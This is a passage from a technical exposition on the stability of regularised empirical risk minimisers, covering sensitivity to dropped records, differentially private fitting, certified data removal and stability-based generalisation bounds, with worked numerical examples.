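Freund and Hopkins instead give the whole problem to a commercial solver that searches for a global optimum. Their method needs a good starting point, and without one it failed in all three simulations that Huang and colleagues used to illustrate the problem. On the gene data it failed even with a good starting point, returning 172 cells whose removal left the slope at 0.0015, just above zero.

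In a regression on about 130 sparrows, dropping one bird reversed the sign of the coefficient for head length. Adding up influences identified that bird, but neither of the more elaborate methods did.

The failures are in searches for a set of records to drop. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no small set exists. Ruling one out requires a lower bound on the number of records that must be dropped to change the result, and Moitra and Rohatgi, Freund and Hopkins, and Rubinstein and Hopkins have all published algorithms for computing such a bound.

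For convex losses with the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², the earlier gradient bound for one replaced record also gives a simple certificate for k dropped records. If the divisor stays at n, the minimiser moves by at most

**(sum of the k largest gradient lengths at w_S) / (λn).**

In the running example with the loss zw, every gradient has length 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 1000, so dropping a record moves the minimiser by at most 0.01. The minimiser is −2, so changing its sign takes more than 200 dropped records. The bound is exact here, because dropping 200 of the 600 records equal to +1 brings the minimiser to 0, and dropping one more makes it positive.

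### How many records may change

Asi and Duchi give a condition for the first-order formula to be accurate in *Near Instance-Optimality in Differential Privacy*. They consider the largest change in one coefficient that anyone can cause by replacing k of the n records. They assume that the gradients of the losses have length at most L and can point in any direction, that the gradients and Hessians are Lipschitz in w, and that the Hessian of the objective at w_S has no eigenvalue below λ. The minimiser must also lie at least

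6Lk/(λn)

from the boundary of the permitted region. The first-order formula then gives the largest change with a relative error of at most a constant times k/n.

The constant is proportional to 1/λ³, so at a fixed sample size, halving the smallest curvature divides the number of records for which the guarantee is useful by eight. This fits the failures above, where a few records supplied most of the curvature or made the other constants very large.

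Broderick and colleagues prove a similar result for dropped records without assuming a common limit on the gradients. If an analyst drops a fraction α of the records, the error is at most of order α, while their bound on the change itself is of order √α. They do not expect the constants to be useful in practice, and the theorem may require α to be smaller than 1/n, in which case it does not cover dropping even one record.

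### Is the test too severe?

Dropping the most influential records is an adversarial test, because it removes the evidence that supports the conclusion. Many sound analyses would fail it, including the analysis of a million normal records above, whose estimate is correct and very precise. Broderick and colleagues prove that a finding of no significant effect always fails in a large enough sample, whatever fraction of records may be dropped, because the shift needed to make the estimate significant shrinks as the sample grows.

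Losing records at random is much less harmful than losing records chosen to change the result. When Huang and colleagues dropped a random 1% of Chatbot Arena's human preferences, the top-ranked model stayed in first place in 77 of 100 trials. On every other leaderboard they tested, the leader stayed first in all 100.

The argument for the test is that real samples are not missing records at random. The households a survey fails to reach may be unusually rich or ill, and a policy may apply to a different population from the one studied. Broderick and colleagues advise treating a result that fails the test as less likely to carry over to somewhat different populations, rather than discarding it.

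Another useful comparison is with the number of records that would have to be dropped in well-behaved data. If the influences in the Mexican microcredit study had followed a normal distribution with the same standard error, reversing the sign would have taken about 31 households. It took one household, so the result is unusually fragile even by the standards of this test. For the Oregon measure of whether people were not in poor health, the same calculation gives about 1.4% of the records. The actual figure was 0.66%, so much of that sensitivity would also appear with normally distributed influences and an effect of the same size.

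## Private release and deletion of records

A hospital that publishes a model fitted to patients' records, or a company that deletes customers' data on request, makes a promise to individuals that must hold whatever the other records are. It therefore needs a bound that covers every sample, whereas an analyst who tests one study needs a bound only for that study's records. The bound of 2L/(λn) on how far a regularised minimiser moves is useful here because it covers every sample.

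### Differential privacy

A fitted parameter can reveal a record exactly. The running example has the loss zw, the penalty 0.05w² and 1000 records, each +1 or −1. Anyone who knows 999 of the records and sees the minimiser −2 can work out the last one.

Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2006, prevents this by making the output random. A randomised fitting method A is τ-differentially private if

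**P(A(S) is in T) ≤ e^τ × P(A(S') is in T)**

for all neighbouring samples S and S' and every set T of outputs. (The usual symbol for τ is ε, which here already denotes the tolerance of an approximate minimiser.) Suppose an observer thinks S and S' equally likely before seeing the output. If τ = 0.1, the output can make the observer at most 52.5% sure of either sample, and if τ = 1, at most 73% sure. With τ = 10 the limit is 99.995%, which protects almost nobody. A weaker version, (τ, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small number δ to the right-hand side.

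### Adding noise to the minimiser

Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, study two ways of making a regularised fit private. The simpler one, output perturbation, releases w_S + b, where b is a random vector with density proportional to exp(−β‖b‖) and

**β = λnτ/(2L).**

The proof uses the movement bound. The output is v only if the noise is v − w_S for sample S, or v − w_S' for sample S'. The lengths of these two vectors differ by at most ‖w_S' − w_S‖ ≤ 2L/(λn), so the two densities at v differ by a factor of at most exp(β × 2L/(λn)) = e^τ.

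In the running example with τ = 1, β is 50 and the noise has an average size of 0.02, the same as the movement it hides, and a standard deviation of 0.028. If the records are random draws, the minimiser already has a standard deviation of 0.31 from sampling, so the added noise reduces accuracy very little.

With p parameters the noise must be larger, with an average length of 2Lp/(λnτ). For 1000 parameters and the same L, λ and n, that is 20, the greatest possible distance between two minimisers. Gaussian noise grows in length only as √p, but gives the weaker (τ, δ) guarantee. For δ = 10⁻⁶, a standard deviation of 0.125 in each coordinate is enough, which makes the length about 4.

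Chaudhuri and colleagues use gradients to bound how far the minimiser moves, so they replace the hinge loss of support vector machines with a smooth approximation. The proof based on the two optimality gaps does not use gradients, so output perturbation also works with the hinge loss itself.

### Why the noise cannot simply follow the sample

Most samples are more stable than the worst case, but scaling the noise to the sample at hand does not protect privacy, because the amount of noise can itself reveal information, as Asi and Duchi point out in *Near Instance-Optimality in Differential Privacy*. Suppose all records are 0 or 1 and the analyst releases the median. With 52 zeros and 49 ones, no single replacement changes the median, so the analyst would add no noise and release exactly 0. With 51 zeros and 50 ones, one replacement can move the median to 1, so the analyst would add noise and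 almost never release exactly 0. The output would therefore almost always reveal which of these two neighbouring samples the analyst used.

Asi and Duchi study a method that adapts to the sample. For each possible output t, let k(t) be the smallest number of records that someone would have to change to make t the exact answer. The method releases t with probability proportional to exp(−τk(t)/2). It is τ-differentially private because replacing one record changes every k(t) by at most 1. With τ = 1, it gives the wrong median 27% of the time for 52 zeros and 49 ones, but only about once in 22,000 releases for 70 zeros and 31 ones. Computing k(t) is easy for a median but can be hard for other fits.

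### Adding noise to the objective

Objective perturbation, the other method of Chaudhuri and colleagues, draws b first and then minimises F_S(w) + b·w/n. In the running example, the minimiser becomes −2 − b/100. For τ = 1 the average size of b is 2, so the released parameter has the same distribution as with output perturbation.

The methods differ when the losses have curvature of their own. For example, a logistic regression might have one feature of size at most 1, n = 10,000, λ = 0.01 and an average loss with curvature 0.2 near the minimum. Output perturbation with τ = 1 still adds noise of average size 0.02, because the noise is scaled for samples in which the losses contribute no curvature. Objective perturbation moves the minimiser by b/(0.21n), where 0.21 is the total curvature, which is about 0.001 on average.

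It can adapt in this way because b does not have to hide the movement of the minimiser. For any released w, exactly one b makes w the minimiser, namely

b = −nλw − [∇ℓ(w, z_1) + ... + ∇ℓ(w, z_n)].

Replacing one record changes this b by at most 2L, whatever λ and n are. It also slightly changes the curvature at w, which alters the density of the output by a further factor. To allow for this, the method subtracts 2 log(1 + c/(λn)) from τ, where c bounds the second derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction and the features have length at most 1. If nothing would be left of τ, the method increases the penalty.

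For logistic regression c is ¼, so even with λ = 5/n the amount set aside is only about 0.1. With this λ the movement bound is 0.4 for any sample size, so the noise in output perturbation would not shrink as n grows.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also compare how many records each method needs to come within g of a reference model's expected loss. Halving g quadruples the number of records needed without privacy. It multiplies the largest additional requirement for privacy by about 2.8 with output perturbation and by 2 with objective perturbation, so privacy adds proportionally less to the total as the accuracy target becomes stricter. In their experiments on two datasets, objective perturbation was generally more accurate than output perturbation.

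### Private fits from approximate minimisers

Stopping before the exact minimum does little harm to output perturbation. If the final gradient norm is always at most g, the analyst only has to increase the noise to cover an extra distance of 2g/λ.

The privacy proof for objective perturbation no longer applies when the solver returns only an approximate minimiser, because the formula for the noise vector b assumes that the gradient is zero. For example, a solver could return even multiples of 10⁻⁹ on one sample and odd multiples on its neighbour. Both results could be very accurate, but the last digit would reveal which sample was used.

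*Towards Practical Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (Iyengar, Near and colleagues, 2019) gives a method, approximate minima perturbation, that preserves privacy even when the solver stops short of the exact minimum. The method adds a random linear term to the objective, runs any solver until the gradient norm is at most g, and then adds Gaussian noise to the result. The exact minimiser of the perturbed objective is already private. By the gradient lemma, the solver's result is within g/λ of it, so the Gaussian noise only has to mask a difference of that size.

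The lemma sets the second layer of noise for a difference of g/λ between neighbouring samples. But the two offsets can point in opposite directions and differ by 2g/λ, so this noise should be twice as large. The correction has little practical effect. In the version of the method that needs no tuning, the second layer accounts for 1% of τ, and leaving it uncorrected raises the total by about 1%.

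In the experiments, the solvers reached g = 1/n² on every dataset. In the running example, this is 0.000001, so the result is within 0.00001 of the exact minimiser. With τ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise in the objective gives the released parameter a standard deviation of about 0.13, and the corrected second layer has a standard deviation of 0.014.

Iyengar and colleagues tested logistic regression and a smoothed support vector machine on nine public datasets and four Uber datasets of 4 to 19 million records each. On the Uber data, private models came within 4 percentage points of the ordinary model's accuracy even under very strict privacy requirements. Approximate minima perturbation was usually the most accurate private method. The main comparison tuned each method's settings for accuracy on the data, and this tuning was not private, but approximate minima perturbation did almost as well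 without it.

### Constraints that depend on the data

So far the same parameters have been feasible for both samples. If one record can also change which parameters are feasible, the new minimiser may be infeasible for the old sample, and the two optimality gaps no longer make sense.

Chen, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2023), in *Private estimation algorithms for stochastic block models and mixture models*, get round this by comparing both minimisers with a point that is feasible for both samples. Suppose that for every parameter u feasible for one sample there is a point v feasible for both, such that the first sample's objective at u and the second's at v differ by at most η, and the two objectives at v also differ by at most η. If both objectives are λ-strongly convex on convex feasible sets, then

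**‖w_S' − w_S‖² ≤ 12η/λ.**

To prove the bound, label the samples so that V(S) ≤ V(S'), and let v be the common point for w_S. Then F_S'(v) ≤ V(S) + η ≤ V(S') + η, and F_S(v) ≤ F_S'(v) + η ≤ V(S) + 2η. By strong convexity, v lies within √(2η/λ) of w_S' and √(4η/λ) of w_S, so the triangle inequality gives the bound.

Assuming that the difference function is Lipschitz cannot improve this to a bound proportional to η. In the earlier example, the points of smallest norm on the two line segments are 0.1 apart. Minimising ½‖w‖² over each segment gives λ = 1 and η = 0.005, and D is zero because the objective is the same for both. The distance of 0.1 equals √(2η/λ), and the same relation holds for smaller versions of the example.

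Chen and colleagues apply the lemma to data from a mixture of k Gaussian distributions, where they estimate an n × n matrix showing which records belong together. The usual constraints require every group to have exactly n/k members. Changing one record could then leave no feasible matrix, so they allow smaller groups and choose an objective that favours large ones. Setting the changed record's row and column to zero then gives a matrix that is feasible for both samples. The estimated matrix typically has a squared norm of about n²/k, and changing one record moves the matrix by a squared distance of at most order n/k, so the relative movement is at most of order 1/√n.

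Their other application has fixed constraints, but the height of D still gives a better bound than its slope, which is rare. The data are links between people in two communities, and the private unit is a single link. Two people are linked with probability (1 + γ)m/n if they are in the same community and (1 − γ)m/n otherwise. The estimate is a matrix of norm about 1 whose entries are at most 1/n in size, so changing a link hardly changes the objective. For n = 10,000, m = 40 and γ = ½, the lemma bounds the matrix's movement by 0.011, while the slope gives a bound of 0.071. Since the constraints are fixed, using the two optimality gaps would lower the bound to 0.0045.

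The privacy guarantee holds for every network, but the accuracy theorem assumes γ√m ≥ 12,800, or more than 160 million links per person. The theorem therefore shows how the error scales, but not how large it would be on a real network.

### What deletion has to achieve

If a person asks a company to delete their record, the company can retrain the model without it. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) seek an update that takes less computation and produces a model nearly indistinguishable from a retrained one. An update gives τ-certified removal if, for every sample, every deleted record and every set T of models, the probability that the updated model is in T is between e^(−τ) and e^τ times the probability that the retrained model is.

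Updated parameters can be close to the retrained ones and still reveal that a deleted record was in the sample. Suppose each record in a ridge regression has its own feature, which is 1 for that record and 0 for all the others. If the sample never contained a record, the coefficient of its feature is zero. An update that leaves the coefficient at 0.001 therefore reveals that the record was once there.

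A differentially private model satisfies certified removal without any update, because it hardly depends on the record being removed. Certified removal is a weaker requirement than differential privacy. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier is not differentially private, but deleting a record from its list removes every trace of that record.

### The single Newton step

Let F' be the objective without the last record, averaged over the other n − 1. The old minimiser does not quite minimise F', because its gradient there is

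∇F'(w_S) = −[∇ℓ(w_S, z_n) + λw_S]/(n − 1).

Guo and colleagues correct this with one Newton step,

**w⁻ = w_S − H⁻¹∇F'(w_S),**

where H is the Hessian of F' at w_S. Unlike the influence formula, this step uses the curvature of the remaining records only. It is therefore exact for the parcels and for every other least-squares problem, with or without a squared penalty, as long as H is invertible.

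For other losses a small gradient remains. The eigenvalues of H are at least λ and the vector in brackets has length at most 2L, so the step is no longer than 2L/(λ(n − 1)). If the Hessian were constant, the gradient at w⁻ would be zero. Suppose instead that the loss's second derivative with respect to the prediction is ν-Lipschitz and the features have length at most 1. The remaining gradient is then at most ν times the squared length of the step:

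**‖∇F'(w⁻)‖ ≤ 4νL²/(λ²(n − 1)²).**

(Guo and colleagues state this for the sum of the losses, which makes their bound n − 1 times larger.) By the gradient lemma, the distance to the minimiser retrained without the record is at most

**4νL²/(λ³(n − 1)²).**

The error therefore scales as 1/(n²λ³). For logistic regression, Guo and colleagues take L = 1 and ν = ¼, which gives the following approximate limits.

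| λ | n | Distance with no update, at most | Distance after one step, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

With weak regularisation, the guarantee after the step can be worse than the guarantee for doing nothing. It is better only when n exceeds 1/(2λ²).

In practice an analyst can compute a much smaller bound on the remaining gradient from the data, by using the actual step instead of the worst-case one and accounting for how the features are spread. If the feature vectors all have length 1 and are spread evenly over 100 directions, accounting for the spread alone makes the bound 100 times smaller.

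### Hiding what remains

Even a tiny remaining gradient can reveal the deleted record through its direction. Guo and colleagues hide this direction as in objective perturbation, by adding a random term b·w to the total loss during the original training. If the total loss has gradient u at the updated model, that model is the exact minimiser for b − u instead of b. The noise therefore only has to hide a shift of length ‖u‖, compared with 2L for differential privacy. In the first row of the table, deletion needs about 200 times less noise than differential privacy.

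The remaining gradients add up over successive deletions. With λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, each logistic-regression deletion adds at most 0.01 to ‖u‖. If the noise can hide a total of 1, the company can delete 100 records one at a time before it has to retrain. Deleting m records in a single step takes less computation, but the bound grows in proportion to m², so one batch of ten uses as much of the total as 100 separate deletions. According to *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025), Marchant and colleagues also proposed a method that retrains once its error bound passes a threshold.

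### As many parameters as records

These guarantees are most useful when n is much larger than p. In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) study regularised models in which p and n grow in proportion. They find that one Newton step is then unreliable even for deleting a single record, but two steps are enough for any fixed number of records. If the number of deletions grows with n, but more slowly than n^(1/3), more steps may be needed.

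Part of the reason is that they add noise directly to the updated parameters. To hide an error of size r, the noise must have average length pr/τ. Because it points in a random direction, it changes a prediction from features of length 1 by about √p × r/τ. With p = 10,000 parameters and τ = 1, hiding an error of 0.01 in the parameters adds noise of about 1 to each prediction.

Zou and colleagues also replace worst-case quantities, such as the Lipschitz constant of the loss, with bounds that hold with high probability over the data, because the worst-case quantities can be very large or infinite in their setting. The resulting guarantee covers every choice of up to m records to delete, for all but a fraction φ of possible samples. Someone whose record belongs to one of the excluded samples has no guarantee, although φ can be very small when n and p are large and m is small.

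### Neural networks

A neural network's objective is not convex, so its Hessian may have negative eigenvalues, and a small gradient no longer shows that the updated parameters are close to those of a retrained network.

One solution is to restrict deletion to a convex part of the problem. If the earlier layers stay fixed and were trained without the records to be deleted, fitting the last layer with logistic loss and a squared penalty is a regularised logistic regression. The Newton step and its guarantee then apply, with the last layer's inputs as features.

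Another option is to train the whole network with differential privacy, using a noisy form of gradient descent that doesn't require convexity. At each step, the analyst shortens any record's gradient that is longer than a fixed limit C, averages the gradients, and adds noise. Replacing a record changes the average by at most 2C/n, whatever the shape of the objective, and the noise hides this change. The limit on the gradients takes the place of strong convexity, but every step uses up part of τ. The guarantee also weakens as more people ask for deletion, because removing k records multiplies τ by k. If τ is 1 for one record, the probabilities for ten records can differ by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

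Other methods for neural networks are designed to meet a weaker standard than certified removal. *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* describes updates intended to approximate a retrained model's prediction performance. Matching performance is not certified removal, since two networks can predict equally well on new data while one still contains traces of the deleted record.

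## Error on new data

A fitted model usually has a lower average loss on its training records than on new ones, because fitting adjusts the parameters to suit the training records. *Stability Results in Learning Theory* (Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio, 2005) gives an extreme example. Every record has a random number between 0 and 1 as its feature and the label 1. The model predicts 1 at each feature value in the training records and 0 everywhere else. Its training loss is 0, so it is an empirical risk minimiser, but it is wrong on every new record.

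That model's prediction at a point depends entirely on whether the point is in the sample. If each record affects the fit only slightly, the training loss and the expected loss must be close on average.

### Exchanging a training record with a fresh one

Q(w) is the expected loss of w on a new record, and Q_S(w) is its average loss on the sample S, both without the regulariser. The generalisation gap is Q(w_S) − Q_S(w_S).

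Recall that, for convex L-Lipschitz losses with the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², the method is uniformly stable with

**γ = 2L²/(λn).**

To bound the expected gap, draw a fresh record z' and let S' be the sample with z' in place of z_i. Since w_S does not depend on z', the mean of ℓ(w_S, z') is the mean of Q(w_S). In S', z' is a training record. S' has the same distribution as S, so the mean of ℓ(w_S', z') equals the mean of ℓ(w_S, z_i). Averaging over i gives

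E[Q(w_S) − Q_S(w_S)] = average over i of E[ℓ(w_S, z') − ℓ(w_S', z')] **≤ γ.**

In the running example, with the loss zw, λ = 0.1 and n = 1000, γ is 0.02. The exchange changes nothing if z' equals z_i, and lowers the loss on z' by exactly 0.02 if they differ. When each record is +1 with probability 0.6, z' and z_i differ with probability 0.48, so the expected gap is 0.0096.

The first relation in the display is an equality, so the expected gap is small only if training on a record has little average effect on the loss at that record. For the model that memorises its sample, this effect is 1. For empirical risk minimisers, Rakhlin and colleagues show that if the average effect tends to zero as the sample grows, the gap itself tends to zero in probability.

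Stability also limits how much worse the regularised fit is than any fixed parameter u of length at most B. The lowest training objective is on average no higher than the expected objective at u, so

E Q(w_S) ≤ Q(u) + (λ/2)B² + 2L²/(λn).

With λ = 2L/(B√n), the last two terms add up to 2LB/√n, whatever the number of parameters.

### From the average to a single sample

An analyst has only one sample, and a small average gap does not rule out a large gap on that sample. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore applied McDiarmid's inequality to the gap. If the losses lie between 0 and M, replacing one record changes Q(w_S) by at most γ and Q_S(w_S) by at most γ + M/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, then,

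gap ≤ γ + (2γn + M)√(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

The earlier support vector machine, with κ = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, has predictions that change by at most 0.02. Capping the hinge loss at 1 gives a loss with γ = 0.02 and M = 1 that is never below the classification error. The expected gap is at most 0.02, but for δ = 0.05 the bound on the gap in a single sample is 4.9, which is uninformative because the loss never exceeds 1.

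The stability term, which is of order γ√n, is the problem. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen describe later papers that reduced it. All the bounds in the table also have a sampling term of order M√(log(1/δ)/n), and the last column is for M = 1 and a fixed δ.

| Authors | Year | Order of the stability term | Order when γ = 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | 2002 | γ√(n log(1/δ)) | 1 |
| Feldman and Vondrák | 2018 | √(Mγ log(1/δ)) | n^(−1/4) |
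| Feldman and Vondrák | 2019 | γ log n log(n/δ) | (log n)²/√n |
| Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy | 2020 | γ log n log(1/δ) | log n/√n |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | 2026 | γ log(1/δ) | 1/√n |

The proofs from 2020 and 2026 use more of the gap's structure than McDiarmid's inequality does. For each i, the model is refitted with a fresh record in place of z_i, and g_i is the refitted model's expected loss minus its loss on z_i, averaged over the fresh record. The refitted model does not depend on z_i, so g_i has mean zero once the other records are fixed. The gap differs from the average of the g_i by at most 2γ.

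Each g_i is the sum of two parts. The first depends only on z_i, and the average of these independent parts gives the sampling term. The second, h_i, has mean zero conditional on z_i and also conditional on all the other records. Replacing any other record changes h_i by at most 2γ. Because of the two mean-zero conditions, the h_i largely cancel, and the root mean square of their average is at most 2γ, with no factor of √n.

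A small failure probability requires a bound on higher moments too. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy divided the records into nested blocks, and adding up the contributions of about log n levels produced the factor of log n. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen treat all pairs of records together. If replacing record j changes h_i by at most γ_ij, they prove that for every p ≥ 2

(E|h_1 + ... + h_n|^p)^(1/p) ≤ 15p √(Σγ_ij²).

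With explicit constants, their bound on the gap is

84γ log(e²/δ) + 2√(v log(e²/δ)/n) + 4M log(e²/δ)/n,

where v is the variance of the fitted model's loss on a new record. For the support vector machine this is 8.4, even worse than the bound from 2002. With a million records and the same λ, the new bound is 0.09 and the old one 0.49. At δ = 0.05, the new stability term is the smaller of the two only when n is above about 29,000.

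### Why the order cannot improve

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen also construct a uniformly stable method whose gap reaches the order of their bound. Each record has many binary features, each equal to 1 with probability ½, so many that in a few per cent of samples some feature equals 1 in more than three quarters of the records. In those samples, the method lowers its loss on every record with that feature, by γ/2 for each training record with the feature above the three-quarters mark. This lowers the loss on at least three quarters of the training records but only half of new records, which adds to the gap.

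Each extra record above the mark adds an amount of order γ to the gap and lowers the sample's probability by at most a constant factor. A gap of order γ log(1/δ) therefore occurs with probability at least δ, as long as it is below M. This method is artificial, and a particular regularised fit may have a much smaller gap.

The sampling term is also unavoidable. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy point out that it is present even for a method that always returns the same parameter, because an average of n losses typically differs from its expected value by an amount of order 1/√n.

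The excess risk avoids this problem because it compares two expected losses. In the running example, the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.06, but the expected objective at the fitted parameter exceeds its minimum by only 0.0048 on average.

### Faster rates for the excess risk

If the losses themselves are λ-strongly convex and L-Lipschitz, with no separate regulariser, the exchange argument bounds the mean excess risk by 2L²/(λn). Since the excess risk is never negative, Markov's inequality bounds it by 2L²/(λnδ) with probability at least 1 − δ. In 2009 Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir, Srebro and Sridharan asked whether log(1/δ) could replace 1/δ for every empirical minimiser, without assuming smooth losses or introducing a dependence on the dimension.

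Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy proved this up to a factor of log n. They used the fact that, for these losses, the mean square of ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(w*, z) is at most 2L²/λ times the excess risk of w, where w* is the parameter with the lowest expected loss. So if w has a small excess risk, the difference between its average loss on a sample and that of w* has a small sampling error.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed the factor of log n and replaced the assumption of strong convexity with quadratic growth. Under quadratic growth, a selection rule may jump between minimisers, so their proof uses the optimal value V(S) instead of the selected parameter.

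### Second differences of the optimal value

Let S^i be the sample with a replacement for record i, S^j the sample with a replacement for record j, and S^ij the sample with both. The second difference

V(S^ij) − V(S^i) − V(S^j) + V(S)

measures how much one replacement alters the effect of the other. If u is a minimiser for S, replacing record j changes the optimal value by

[ℓ(u, z_j') − ℓ(u, z_j)]/n − r,

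where r is the excess of u over the new minimum. The earlier estimates for neighbouring minimiser sets put r between 0 and 8L²/(λn²).

After a replacement of record i, the same formula applies with a minimiser v for S^i instead of u, and some such v lies within 4L/(λn) of u. Going from u to v changes the first term by at most (2L/n) × 4L/(λn) = 8L²/(λn²), and r changes by at most the same amount. The second difference therefore has size at most

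**16L²/(λn²).**

In the running example, changing one +1 to −1 raises the optimal value by 0.00398, and changing a second raises it by a further 0.00394. The second difference is −0.00004, which is within the bound of 0.00016. The optimal value is therefore almost a sum of separate contributions from the records.

To reach the expected loss, let u be any minimiser for S, replace record i by a fresh draw and average over that draw. The formula for the change in V shows that [Q(u) − ℓ(u, z_i)]/n is at most the average change in V plus 8L²/(λn²). Summing over all the records gives

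Q(u) ≤ V(S) + Σ [average of V(S^i) − V(S)] + 8L²/(λn).

The right-hand side does not contain u, so the inequality covers all empirical minimisers at once, and the selection rule no longer matters.

If V were a sum of one-record contributions, the first two terms on the right would add up to the mean of V(S), which is at most the lowest expected loss. The departure from such a sum satisfies the same two centring conditions as the h_i, and the second differences bound its sensitivities by 32L²/(λn²). The moment inequality then bounds the departure by an amount of order L² log(1/δ)/(λn).

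### The theorem and its constant

Suppose the losses are L-Lipschitz and the training objectives for all samples have quadratic growth with the same λ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every ε-minimiser then has an excess risk of at most

**1310 L² log(e²/δ)/(λn) + L√(2ε/λ).**

The second term accounts for the distance to an exact minimiser, and training needs the same accuracy as before. Each loss here includes any penalty, so the penalty's slope contributes to L.

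For L = 1, λ = 0.1, n = 1000 and δ = 0.05, log(e²/δ) is about 5.0 and the first term is 65.4. But the assumptions alone limit the excess risk of every permitted parameter to 2L²/λ = 20. At this δ, the theorem improves on this limit only when n is above about 3,270, whatever L and λ are.

For strongly convex losses, Markov's inequality gives 0.4 with the same numbers, and the theorem gives a smaller number only when δ is below about 1 in 7,000. The theorem's improvement is in its rate, which has no factor of log n or 1/δ.

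The true excess risk can be far smaller than any of these numbers. Let the loss be 0.05(w − z)², where w lies between −5 and 5 and z is −5 or 5 with equal probability. Then L = 1 and λ = 0.1, and the minimiser is the sample mean. With 1000 records its excess risk averages 0.00125 and exceeds 0.005 in only about 5% of samples.

Smooth losses allow a more useful bound. For nonnegative, λ-strongly convex losses with curvature at most β and no constraints, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen bound the excess risk by

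14βσ² log(6/δ)/(λ²n) + 10βG² log²(6/δ)/(λ²n²)

when n ≥ 4β/λ. Here σ² is the variance of the gradient at w* and G is its greatest length there. In the example this gives 0.17. The proof needs concentration only at the single parameter w*, like the earlier comparison of two independent samples. If σ² is itself of order 1/n, the bound shrinks like 1/n². In the example σ² is fixed, and the excess risk is typically of order 1/n.

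### Convex problems where empirical minimisers fail

Without a growth condition, empirical minimisers of convex Lipschitz losses may do badly on new data even when another method does well. In supervised classification and regression, any learnable problem is learnable by empirical risk minimisation, because the training loss approaches the expected loss for all parameters at once. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, showed that with more general losses, empirical risk minimisation can fail on a learnable problem.

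In one high-dimensional construction, the parameters are vectors w of length at most 1, and each coordinate is switched on or off in each record with probability ½. The loss is the length of w after setting the switched-off coordinates to zero. It is convex, with L = 1, and is zero on every record when w = 0.

In a sample of 10 records, a given coordinate is off in every record with probability 1/1024. With 5000 coordinates, more than 99% of samples have at least one coordinate that is off in every record. The vector with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere has training loss 0 but expected loss ½. More records do not help if the dimension grows fast enough, and with infinitely many coordinates the problem arises at every sample size.

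The minimum-norm rule would select w = 0 here, but it no longer helps if we subtract 0.01(w_1/2 + w_2/4 + w_3/8 + ...) from the loss on every record. This term slightly lowers the loss for positive coordinates, but using a coordinate that is on in any of the 10 records raises the average loss by more than the term lowers it. When some coordinates are off in all 10 records, the only empirical minimiser therefore has length 1 and uses only those coordinates. Its expected loss is at least 0.49, while w = 0 still has zero loss.

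Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² with λ = 2/√10 shrinks the minimiser to a length below 0.01, and its expected loss is also below 0.01. For larger samples, the bound of 2LB/√n guarantees that regularisation with λ of order 1/√n learns the problem in any dimension.

As with the lasso, this is consistent with the bounds for quadratic growth. If only one record switches a coordinate on, moving a distance of 1 along that coordinate raises the original training loss by 1/n. Therefore λ is at most 2/n, and L²/(λn) is at least ½ for every sample size.

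Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen give a related example that needs only 2n coordinates, each between −1 and 1. In a simplified form, each record picks a coordinate j at random and has the loss (1 − w_j)²/4. An empirical minimiser can put −1 in every coordinate that no record picked. At least half the coordinates are unpicked, so its expected loss is at least ½ on every sample, although setting all the coordinates to 1 gives zero loss. They use the full version to disprove a 2025 theorem of Zhu and colleagues that stated a rate of 1/n² up to logarithms. In this example the permitted region grows with the dimension, so B is of order √n and the guarantee of 2LB/√n does not shrink as n grows.

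Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that every learnable problem has a stable learning rule whose average training loss approaches the minimum as the sample grows. The regularised fit is such a rule in the problem with switched coordinates. A penalty of order 1/√n makes it stable and raises its training loss by at most the same order.
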